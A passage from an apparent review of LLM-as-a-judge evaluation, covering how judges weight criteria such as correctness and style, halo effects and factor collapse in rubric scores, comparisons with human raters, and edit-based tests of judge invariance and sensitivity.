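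A single set of weights can fit a judge's verdicts poorly if the judge applies different criteria to different questions. Suppose a judge decides half of all questions on correctness alone and the other half on style alone, and the two scores are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Every verdict then follows exactly from the criteria, but the best single equation gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and leaves half of the variation unexplained. A polynomial equation does no better, because the scores don't indicate which criterion decides a given question. With five such criteria, each deciding a fifth of the questions, 80% of the variation is unexplained.

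In principle, then, GPT-4o-mini's 26% could come entirely from a judge sensibly adapting its weights. DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning exceeds even the extreme case of 80%, so adapting weights can't fully explain its figure unless it sometimes counted a good score against an answer. Real criterion scores also tend to rise and fall together, which limits how much changing weights can affect the verdict. Feuer and colleagues defined a direct test, called context stability, but don't report its results. The test sorts the questions into clusters, fits separate weights to each cluster and measures how much the weights differ.

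Noise may also explain some of the residual. When the software could not find a label in the judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores but with 13% and 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's in the two runs without reasoning. Each false tie weakens the relationship between the scores and the verdict. Judges are also inconsistent between runs. About a fifth of GPT-4.1's outcomes changed when Yorke repeated an identical set-up, and no equation can predict those changes. Running each comparison several times would show how much of the residual is due to chance.

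DeepSeek's result probably arises in part because its verdicts don't follow its own scores, but these data can't separate that from erratic labelling. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because if the criteria account for a tenth of the variation in a judge's verdicts, its fitted weights are a poor guide to any particular decision.

### Separating what a judge notices from what it values

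The largest regression study of LLM judges so far is *JudgeProfile*, which researchers at Meta and three universities published in September 2026. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and gave them to 21 judges, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion. Each judge chose an overall winner for each pair and, in separate requests, identified which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including factual accuracy, warmth and verbosity. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, once with the answers in each order, for a total of 182.7 million requests.

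They use "perception" for a judge's comparisons on single attributes and "prioritization" for the influence of those attributes on its verdict. The distinction matches the two explanations for a wrong verdict in the pasta example, that the judge missed an error or that it gave the error little weight. Asking about each attribute separately also keeps one label from influencing the next, which could happen in the Arena-Hard experiments.

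In one case, a user asked a chatbot for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. In answer A, the chatbot explained, rather clumsily, that it had no concept of response time and offered instructions for setting an alarm. In answer B, it said it would send the reminder. The judges split 10 to 11 on which answer was better, but 17 of them found A more open about its limitations, none disagreed, and all 21 found B more direct. Seven human raters were unanimous on both attributes but split 3 to 4 on which answer was better.

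Two judges usually agreed on how answers compared on individual attributes, even when they chose different winners. The researchers call this "hidden consensus". Judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different winners. These averages cover 19 judges and exclude two small Qwen models that chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. Including those models lowers agreement between judges who chose different winners to 83.6%.

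Judges agree least on correctness. Across all 21 judges, when judges picked different winners, they still agreed on verbosity 92.5% of the time, but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on whether the final answer was correct 66.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was generally lower on the attributes that influenced verdicts most, averaging 76.8% for the most influential quarter of attributes and 87.1% for the least influential quarter.

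Judges can also agree and be wrong. In the reminder example, 20 of the 21 judges considered B better grounded, and none chose A. But B promises a reminder that the chatbot can't set, and the dataset's label favours A.

The figure of 85.9% also depends on a strict filter. The researchers counted an attribute comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which was true of about 22% of the comparisons in pairs with different winners. They asked for the overall verdict in only one order, so they couldn't filter it the same way. When they also used a single reading of each attribute, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on winners, and the apparent advantage disappeared. The safer conclusion is that judges often agree on an attribute when each judge's answer is the same in both orders, which doesn't show that they see answers alike in general.

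### How the judges' weights differ

To estimate priorities, the researchers fitted a logistic equation to each judge's own verdicts, with one weight for each of the 87 attributes. The fitted equations predicted about 82% of verdicts on pairs that they had not seen during fitting. (This is a rate of correct predictions, for which guessing would give about 50%, so it isn't comparable with the R² values in the table above.)

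The weights were stable within each judge. The researchers split the data in half, fitted each half separately and corrected for the smaller samples, which gave reliabilities from 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 means identical weight profiles. Between judges, the mean correlation of the weights was only 0.609. Estimation error would keep this correlation below 1 even if all judges had the same weights. However, a simulation in which 19 judges shared one set of weights produced a mean correlation of 0.944, so error accounts for only a small part of the difference between judges.

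The weights might also have differed because the judges perceived the answers differently. To test this, the researchers replaced each judge's attribute comparisons with the majority view of all 19 and fitted the weights again. The mean correlation was 0.575, and predictions were almost as accurate as before, so the judges do seem to value different things. The researchers also examined cases where two judges agreed on every attribute both had firmly assessed, with at least 20 such attributes. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. With a minimum of 40 attributes, that share fell to 7.5%, so some of the disagreement may come from qualities that one of the judges had not firmly assessed.

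Perception also matters. Replacing a judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, while replacing its attribute comparisons instead lowered it to 73.9%. The researchers warn that the two replacements are not equally large changes, so the figures can't be used to rank weights and perception by importance.

These results only partly agree with those from Arena-Hard, where style followed the verdict most closely. *JudgeProfile* scales the size of each weight so that the average attribute has an importance of 1. On that scale, the eleven attributes related to correctness average 1.61 and the ten related to style average 0.70. The correctness of the final answer has an importance of 3.94, second only to harmfulness, but factual accuracy has 1.15, below empathy (1.62), clarity (1.56) and warmth (1.41).

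Because the attributes overlap, some of the weight assigned to final-answer correctness may belong to factual accuracy. A large weight also matters only when the two answers differ on that attribute. The average judge gave a firm view on final-answer correctness in 37% of pairs and on verbosity in 70%, so verbosity had more chances to affect the verdict despite its smaller weight. The study is still evidence against a general rule that LLM judges put style before correctness, because correctness often counted heavily when the judges tested could recognise a difference.

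### Fitting weights to a different standard

A regression can also fit weights to someone else's verdicts. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) set a precedent by working out when a model fitted to a clinician's judgments would predict more accurately than the clinician. *JudgeProfile* kept each judge's attribute comparisons but chose the weights that best reproduced a dataset's reference labels, which came from people, other AI models or answer keys. It fitted separate weights for each dataset on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

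Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of the gain came from one dataset, RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65% to 94%. The researchers used only RM-Bench pairs in which the preferred answer was plain and the rejected one elaborate, so penalising length and formatting could be enough to pick the right answer. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

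On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, reweighting lowered average agreement from 73.2% to 70.9%. Nine of the ten judges that started above 80% got worse. Kimi-K3, for example, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The test set had only 154 pairs, but the loss makes sense because a strong judge can work through a problem and reject an answer for one wrong step, whereas the fitted equation applies the same weights to every problem in the dataset.

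The researchers used four models to compare reweighting with two other ways of adapting a judge: fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on labelled pairs, and a rubric that named the six attributes with the largest fitted weights. The table gives the percentage agreement with the reference labels.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
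| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric with six attributes | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting with six attributes | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on every model. With all 35,156 training labels, fine-tuning won on three of the four, perhaps because it can change how a judge perceives answers or vary its priorities by question. Each fine-tuning condition had only one run, so small differences may not be reliable. Reweighting needs far more computation for each verdict. Comparing two answers on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 requests, though six attributes need only 12 and preserve most of the benefit.

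Rubric prompting improved all four judges, but it helped three of them less than reweighting with the same six attributes did, and helped Qwen3.5-27B about equally. The researchers then inferred weights from the new verdicts and compared them with the weights fitted to the labels, to test whether the rubrics had changed how the judges weighted the attributes. On Qwen3.5-4B, agreement with the labels rose by three percentage points, but the inferred weights moved further from those fitted to the labels. On all four models, the original attribute comparisons also predicted the new verdicts less well than they had predicted the original verdicts. The rubrics may have changed how the judges compared responses on each attribute as well as how they weighted the attributes, but the researchers didn't repeat the attribute questions with the rubric in place.

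## When separate criteria receive nearly the same score

Estimating a judge's weights from its criterion scores works best when each score is a separate measurement, but the scores often rise and fall together. One possible cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an answer influences its scores on separate criteria. A favorable impression may lead a judge to give an answer a high score for correctness without checking its facts.

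### The halo effect in human ratings

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after studying ratings that army officers gave their men. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports some of his figures. When one rater scored 137 aviation cadets, the scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with those for physique and 0.64 with those for character. When eight raters scored the same men, the scores for general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with those for flying ability, a highly specialised skill. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high to reflect the men's actual qualities.

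Later researchers measured halo in several ways. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 studies and found four:

- the correlations between scores on different criteria
- the number of underlying factors in those correlations, where a single factor means the most halo
- how little one rater's scores for one person vary across the criteria
- how far particular raters favour particular people on all criteria at once

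Saal and colleagues also relayed a distinction that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson drew between two forms of halo. In the weak form, the general impression only fills gaps where the evidence is ambiguous. In the strong form, it changes scores even when the rater has enough information to judge each quality separately. An LLM judge shows the weak form if it can't verify a claim about an obscure software library and marks it correct because the answer is well written. It shows the strong form if it can state how little salt raises the boiling point of water, but overlooks the false cooking tip because the answer is charming. Only an experiment can demonstrate the strong form, because correlations alone don't show what the rater could have noticed.

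A 1949 study found that raters gave more similar scores to traits printed close together on the rating form. The same may happen when an LLM judge writes all its labels in a single reply.

### How halo distorts estimated weights

Suppose a judge scores six answers to the pasta question separately on correctness and style, each from 1 to 5, and gives each answer an overall verdict from 1 to 10. An expert also checks the facts and scores correctness from 1 to 5. All the numbers are invented.

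| Answer | Judge's correctness score | Judge's style score | Judge's verdict | Expert's correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The judge's correctness and style scores correlate at 0.96 with each other, and each correlates at 0.99 with the verdict. Least squares gives an exact fit with equal weights: verdict = correctness + style. But the first five answers each have the same score for correctness and style, so they would fit any two weights that add up to 2, and the division between the weights depends entirely on the sixth answer. If its verdict had been 6, the equation would be verdict = 2 × correctness, and if it had been 8, verdict = 2 × style.

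Regression weights become unstable when the scores for two criteria are highly correlated. If the correlation is *r*, the variance of each estimated weight is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²) times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. The multiplier is 1.3 when *r* is 0.5, about 5 when it is 0.9 and about 50 when it is 0.99. Collecting more verdicts makes up for this, since the variance shrinks as the sample grows.

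The other problem is that the verdict may not depend on the criterion scores at all, and more data can't solve it. Suppose the verdict is simply the judge's general impression, with a variance of 1. Each criterion score is that same impression plus random error, with an error variance of 0.5 for correctness and 0.1 for style. Even with unlimited data, regressing the verdict on both scores gives correctness a weight of 0.15 and style a weight of 0.77. The judge used neither score to reach the verdict, but style looks five times as important because its score contains less error. The near-perfect correlation between style and the verdict in the 2024 Arena-Hard data could have arisen in the same way.

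### Halo and true correlation

Scores on separate criteria also correlate when the qualities they measure do, and answers that are good in one way tend to be good in others. Solomonson and Lance (1997) call this correlation between qualities "true halo" and the effect of the rater's general impression "halo rater error".

In the invented table, the expert's correctness scores have almost no correlation with the judge's style scores (−0.02), so the 0.96 correlation between the judge's own correctness and style scores doesn't come from the facts in the answers. If the expert's scores had matched the judge's, the same 0.96 would have accurately described six answers in which the better-written ones were also more correct. The judge's scores are identical in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart from those scores alone.

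Research on human raters suggests that the correlations between ratings are a poor guide to the true correlations between the qualities being rated. In the 1988 experiment *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the qualities were actually correlated. Only extreme differences between the sets produced reliable differences in the correlations between ratings. The 1993 review *Nature and consequences of halo error* concluded that researchers had not managed to separate true from illusory halo, and proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research.

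Scores can also correlate because the rubric's criteria overlap, even without a halo effect or a tendency for good answers to do well on several criteria. In the five-criterion Arena-Hard prompt, correctness includes following the user's instructions about style and formatting, so an answer in the wrong format can properly lose on both correctness and style.

### Factor analysis of the 2024 judgments

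Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why a larger set of scores rise and fall together. If pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and physics, while marks in French and history form a separate group, two factors may explain most of the pattern. The analysis describes each score, on a standardised scale, as

criterion score = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + a part unique to the criterion

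When the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between a criterion and a factor. The sum of a criterion's squared loadings is its communality, the share of its variation that the factors explain. Researchers name the factors themselves, based on which criteria have large loadings.

In 2024, Feuer and colleagues analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments on Arena-Hard-Auto, leaving out the overall verdict. The three factors they kept together explain 64% of the variation in the five scores.

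| Criterion | "Quality" | "Accuracy" | "Brevity" | Communality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 93% |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 87% |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 4% |

Correctness, completeness and style all load at about 0.8 on the first factor, which explains 41% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues inferred that the three labels overlap strongly in many judgments. Correctness also has another loading of 0.57, which they took as a sign that it can vary on its own, as when an answer is right but incomplete or badly presented.

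Multiplying two criteria's loadings on each factor and adding the products gives their approximate correlation. For correctness and style, this is (0.81 × 0.81) + (0.57 × 0.33) + (0.10 × −0.33), or about 0.81. The correlation is about 0.85 for correctness and completeness, and 0.90 for completeness and style. Correctness and style labels thus share about two thirds of their variation, but they are not interchangeable. A correlation of 0.81 roughly triples the variance of the estimated weights, which is manageable with thousands of verdicts.

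The exact division between "Quality" and "Accuracy" is much less certain. Five criteria give only ten correlations, but a three-factor solution has twelve free loadings even after the researcher chooses how to rotate the factors (a step that makes the loadings easier to read). Other sets of loadings could therefore fit just as well. The 99.5% communality for correctness is another warning sign, because it leaves almost no room for random error in the judge's labels. The strong overlap between correctness, completeness and style doesn't depend on which set of loadings is used, since it appears in the correlations themselves.

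Safety scores correlate only weakly with scores on the other criteria. Feuer and colleagues found this troubling and suggested that the safety label measures something almost entirely independent of the others. A simpler explanation is that few of the benchmark's mostly technical prompts involve safety. The judge would then call a tie on nearly every prompt, and a few unusual prompts would determine the correlations.

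### Factor collapse in the 2025 study

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues reported a more extreme overlap. They measured it with rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the distances between values. Averaged over four judges, the correlations exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. They call this factor collapse, meaning that criteria the rubric treats as distinct behave almost like one.

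The paper doesn't make clear whether these correlations compare individual judgments or average scores for each model. Averages would make the overlap look stronger, as the 2024 data suggest. Safety scores followed the verdict closely in GPT-4o-mini's averages for the ten stronger models, but in GPT-4o's individual judgments, the factors explained only 4% of the variation in safety scores.

The collapse seen with the older models from 2024 recurred with ten other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores from all four judges again produced a few dominant factors, and criteria loaded on several factors at once.

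The researchers are ultimately concerned with discriminant validity, which they define as the extent to which a benchmark gives a meaningfully distinct signal for each criterion in its rubric. They measure it in two ways.

The cross-loading ratio compares a criterion's loading on its own factor with its largest loading on any other:

cross-loading ratio = loading on own factor ÷ largest absolute loading on another factor

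A higher ratio means better separation. Feuer and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5, based on a rule of thumb that the main loading should be at least 0.40 and the others below 0.30. They then use an S-shaped function to convert the ratio to a value between 0 and 1, so 1.5 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.73.

The formula assumes that each criterion has its own factor, which the 2024 results don't support. If we treat the largest loading in each row of the table above as the criterion's own, correctness has a ratio of 0.81 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.4, and falls just short of the threshold. Style has a ratio of about 2.4 and passes easily, even though it shares its main factor with completeness. A criterion can therefore pass despite having the kind of overlap that the measure is supposed to detect.

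The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, avoids this problem by using correlations directly. It treats each question in the benchmark as a separate test item:

HTMT = average correlation between items of two different criteria ÷ √(average correlation within the first criterion × average correlation within the second)

Suppose correctness scores on different questions have an average correlation of 0.50 with each other, as do style scores, and correctness scores have an average correlation of 0.45 with style scores. HTMT is then 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. A value near 1 means that a correctness score predicts a style score almost as well as it predicts another correctness score, while a value near 0 means that the two criteria are distinct.

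Feuer and colleagues average the converted cross-loading ratio, 1 minus HTMT, and Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency within one criterion) into one index of "psychometric validity". They report substantial uncertainty as measured by this index but give no table of its values. Neither the cross-loading ratio nor HTMT distinguishes a halo effect from a true correlation between criteria. If the tested models range from very weak to very strong, HTMT could be close to 1 even for a judge that scored every criterion perfectly.

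### An audit against human raters

Comparing LLM judges with people can show whether the judges have an unusual amount of halo. Sunkavalli (2026) attempted this comparison with student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam that marks five competencies from 0 to 200 each. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored every essay three times, giving all five scores in one short reply with no room to reason first.

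To remove some of the true correlation, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It predicts the odds that a judge will choose one score level over the level below:

log odds = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − repetition effect − threshold for the level

The model estimates a single quality value for each essay from all the raters' scores. A standardised residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, divided by the expected spread. Residual halo is the average correlation between these residuals over the ten pairs of competencies. For example, if the model predicts 120 on every competency and a judge gives 160 on all five, the residuals are all positive. A judge has high residual halo if its scores on all five competencies often depart from the predictions together, above them on some essays and below them on others.

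The judges' residual halo averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli took a human baseline from two sets of English essays in the ASAP collection, each scored by two trained raters on several traits. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges seemed to show more halo than the human raters, whose pooled figure was 0.148. But the difference of 0.116 only just exceeded the planned margin of 0.10, and the judges had scored Portuguese essays under different rubrics.

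Sunkavalli then had eleven of the judges score the two English sets on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model per set to all the scores. The result reversed:

| Essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the higher of the two human raters. On set 8, two judges fell between the human raters, and the rest were below both. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges had more halo than trained raters, but considered the question unresolved. He had not originally planned the second comparison and ran it after he knew the first result.

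The human halo figures rose from 0.00–0.26 when the model included only people to 0.36–0.59 when it also included the judges, even though the human scores were the same. One likely reason is that eleven of the thirteen raters in the joint model were LLMs, so its estimate of each essay's quality mostly followed the LLM scores. A person who scored an essay higher than the LLMs did would have positive residuals on every trait, which the formula counts as halo even if the person had assessed each trait carefully. The Portuguese data fit this explanation. One set of human scores shared a model with twelve judges, and its residual halo was 0.48, almost as high as that of the worst judge. The reversed result is therefore weak evidence that people show more halo than LLM judges. It mainly shows that the first comparison can't support the claim that people show less.

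### Scoring one criterion at a time

If the overlap arises because the judge writes all its scores in one reply, asking about each criterion separately should reduce it. Feuer and colleagues tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto by scoring correctness, conciseness and style in separate runs, using two baseline models. The absolute scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They concluded that scoring the criteria together had not caused the problems they found.

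This is reasonable for the rankings but too strong for individual verdicts. A stable order of models doesn't show whether the correctness and style labels for the same answer became less alike, and the researchers give no correlations between the separately obtained labels. They also didn't isolate completeness, which overlaps with style more than correctness does.

In the essay audit, Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges rescore 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate request for each competency. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. About half of the halo therefore seems to come from scoring the competencies together. The rest could come from true correlations that the Rasch model doesn't capture, or from a general impression that the judge forms each time it reads the essay. Separate requests can't prevent that impression, because the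 judge still sees the whole text.

Other developers have moved away from joint scoring. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) reports that scoring several criteria in one prompt substantially degraded performance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores each criterion in a separate request in its main runs, partly to avoid halo effects.

Judges can distinguish criteria sharply when each is scored in a separate request. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval benchmark on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. They measured agreement between criteria with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It averaged only 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen. Three expert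 raters separated the criteria about as clearly, while crowd workers gave all four nearly the same score. Alpha also falls when one criterion receives consistently lower scores than another, so these figures don't rule out some correlation between criteria.

Haldar and colleagues found similar distinctions in the models' internal activity. For each criterion, they looked for features that were active mainly on summaries the experts had rated well, or mainly on those they had rated badly. The sets of features were partly different for each criterion.

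A judge can score each criterion differently and still be wrong. On fluency, agreement with the experts was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, both worse than chance. The rubric may have contributed, because it asked for text without formatting problems and every summary in the benchmark is in lower case. A judge that marked all of them down for missing capitals would have scored fluency separately from the other criteria, but based on something the experts had ignored.

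## Testing judges with controlled changes to style and content

A researcher can find out how a judge would have scored the same answer in different words by editing the answer and running the judge again. Scores the judge has already given can't show this. If nothing else has changed, the edit caused any consistent difference in the verdict.

Edits sometimes show that a feature predicts a difference between judges' scores without causing it, as was true of length and style in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026). Two Gemma judges scored the same texts differently, and length and style were the visible features that best predicted the gap. The researchers took the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps and had another model edit them. One edit cut each text to about 70% of its length but kept every technical claim and number. The other kept the length and removed hedges and rhetorical emphasis.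 The gap changed by 0.02 standard deviations after the cuts and 0.04 after the change of tone, neither distinguishable from zero. The judges also rescored the unedited texts, and the new gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones, so noisy scoring doesn't explain the result.

### Four versions of one answer

To learn how a judge weighs style against correctness, a researcher needs an edit that changes the style but not the claims, an edit that changes the claims, and a pair of answers in which the better-written one is less correct. Four versions of the pasta answer cover all three cases. In this invented example, a judge scores each version from 1 to 10.

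| | Plain wording | Charming wording |
|---|---|---|
| All claims true | 7 | 8 |
| False tip about salt | 5 | 7 |

The false tip lowers the score by two points in plain wording and by one in charming wording. The judge evidently detects the error but deducts less for it when the prose is attractive, which is the strong form of the halo effect. In the conflict pair, the plain, true answer and the charming, false one both score 7. As in the original pasta example, the verdict alone would not show what caused it.

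*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing judges, generates some edits that should reverse the judge's decision and others that change only the format, phrasing or length and should leave the score unchanged. Conflicts between style and correctness also occur without editing. *DSArena* (2026) looks for them among 500 comparisons of data-science reports by selecting those where the judges agree that one report has better figures and the other is more correct. These pairs are more realistic than edited ones, but the judges decide which report is correct, so the selection doesn't account for errors that they all miss.

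### Making the penalties comparable

Fairly comparing how much judges penalize factual and stylistic changes requires edits of similar size, which the 2024 Arena-Hard experiment lacked. *Beyond Scores* (2026) controls size by altering a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each text. This works for swapped names, dates and negations, but the paper leaves out style changes because they spread over many words. Changing equal numbers of words also wouldn't guarantee equal harm, since a single "not" can reverse a medical instruction.

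A graded series is more informative. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026), a language model paraphrases a correct answer and then adds errors in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the first step moves the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and the second changes the year to 1781. By the last step, the answer states that the colonies escaped Spanish rule. A good judge should lower its scores steadily as the errors accumulate. In the experiments, which date from 2025, prompted judges tracked the decline less well than a method that splits an answer into single claims and checks each one. A matching series of increasingly rude or repetitive versions would show how many false claims lower a score as much as a given fault of style.

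The unedited paraphrase at the start of the series is also a control. When a model rewrites an answer to change the feature under study, it also changes rhythm and word choice, and a judge may react to those changes. In the Arena-Hard experiment, a model made the stylistic edits and people made the factual ones, so any drop in score caused by a model's rewriting affected only the stylistic penalties.

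People should also confirm what each edit did. Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare machine-made and expert-made versions without knowing which was which, and the evaluators rated 85% of the pairs as ties. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* shows why such checks are needed. A model instructed to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning added phrases such as "as is well known", which made claims that weren't in the evidence. In a first batch of 46 sentence pairs, human annotators found that one version claimed more than the other in 67.4%. Three new prompts didn't fix the problem, but an automatic filter for such phrases reduced the rate to 10.9%. Models can also be unreliable at checking edits. In an earlier version of the procedure, a model had to decide whether an edit had strengthened a claim. It missed all 12 genuine cases, each time acknowledging the change in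 a note but denying that it mattered.

Lastly, each comparison needs repeated runs and both orders of presentation. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) usefully tests style and facts on the same items, comparing a correct answer with a bulleted version of itself and, separately, with a hallucinated answer. But it presents the bulleted and plain versions in only one order, so a judge that favors one position would appear to favor a format. The bullet-point result also depends on the length of the answer, presumably because a bullet point changes the appearance of a three-word answer more than that of a paragraph.

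### Invariance and sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, published in August 2026, turns the two kinds of edit into two measures:

S = probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves what the judge is supposed to measure

R = probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes it

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity, and neither is enough alone. A judge that calls every answer "acceptable" has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A simple average gives both of these useless judges 0.5. The paper also proves that any combination of S and R is possible, so even perfect invariance to length, format and tone would not show whether a judge reacts to a false claim.

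Comparing judges on R is also fair only when their S is similar. Most judges return a score, which has to be converted into a verdict using a cut-off. A cut-off that registers smaller changes raises R but usually lowers S, because it also registers more changes that should not matter. The researchers therefore asked every judge for a graded score, set the cut-offs themselves, and compared the judges at settings where S was at least 0.90.

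The judges had to assess whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Three annotators read 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. They confirmed that 246 edits had changed the strength or reach of the claim as intended and that 96 had left it unchanged. The last two columns of the table divide R between the two types of overclaiming discussed below.

| Judge | S | R | R, wider claims | R, stronger claims |
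|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

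On average, the verdict changed after 5.5% of the harmless edits and 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong or too broad. The judges reacted to the content but missed about two thirds of the changes that people had confirmed.

The test's design limits how far this result generalizes. The judges are mostly small or inexpensive models, and the spread from 0.093 to 0.561 suggests that stronger ones would do better. The study covered four domains but doesn't report results for each. Its harmless edits changed formatting, formality and the order of clauses. The researchers dropped edits that made the text longer because annotators couldn't agree on whether those versions preserved a claim. The high S is therefore not evidence that these judges ignore length.

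The comparison with people is also uneven because the annotators saw both sentences side by side, while the judges gave the verdicts used in R on each version separately, which makes a deleted "may" easier to miss. Some of the reactions may also have been due to chance, since Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, repeated its own grade for the same item only 41% of the time. However, its low rate of changes after harmless edits shows that the cut-off removed most of this noise.

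R also counts a change in either direction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small Qwen judge assessed 493 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response was written to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. The verdict changed in the right direction for 37.7% of the pairs and in the wrong direction for 17.8%. A measure that ignores direction would combine the two and put the judge's sensitivity at 55.5%.

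### Wider claims and stronger claims

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* distinguishes overclaiming in scope from overclaiming in strength. If the evidence supports "pasta may take longer to cook in this hill town", then "pasta may take longer to cook in every hill town" overclaims in scope because it covers more cases. "Pasta takes much longer to cook in this hill town" covers the same case but overclaims in strength. R averaged 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, a difference of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). R was higher for scope edits with all seven judges, though by only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout.

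Changes in sentence length don't seem to explain the difference. Scope edits changed sentence length by about as much as strength edits did, 5.0% compared with 5.3%. Scope edits more often made the sentence longer, and the judges tended to rate longer sentences as slightly better supported. That would have hidden some of the overclaiming in the scope edits and narrowed the difference.

The boundary between strength and scope edits is less certain. Judges reacted most to stronger quantifiers, such as "all" for "some", and to claims extended to a neighbouring subject (both 0.445). They reacted least to deleted hedges (0.210) and added intensifiers (0.235). The study counts deleting the conditions under which an effect was observed as a strength edit, but its R of 0.379 was higher than that of two of the four kinds of scope edit. Arguably it belongs with scope, since a claim without conditions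 covers more cases. Moving it there would widen the difference between the categories to about 0.16. The researchers report that a similar grouping, made after they had seen the results, explains more of the variation between edits.

The paper's abstract adds that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, which would explain why models told to be accurate sometimes overgeneralise more. According to the body of the paper, nobody has run the experiment that would test this, so it remains a prediction.

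### SciStyleBench

Whether style can outweigh substance is the subject of a second benchmark from August 2026. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 produce 15 versions of each:

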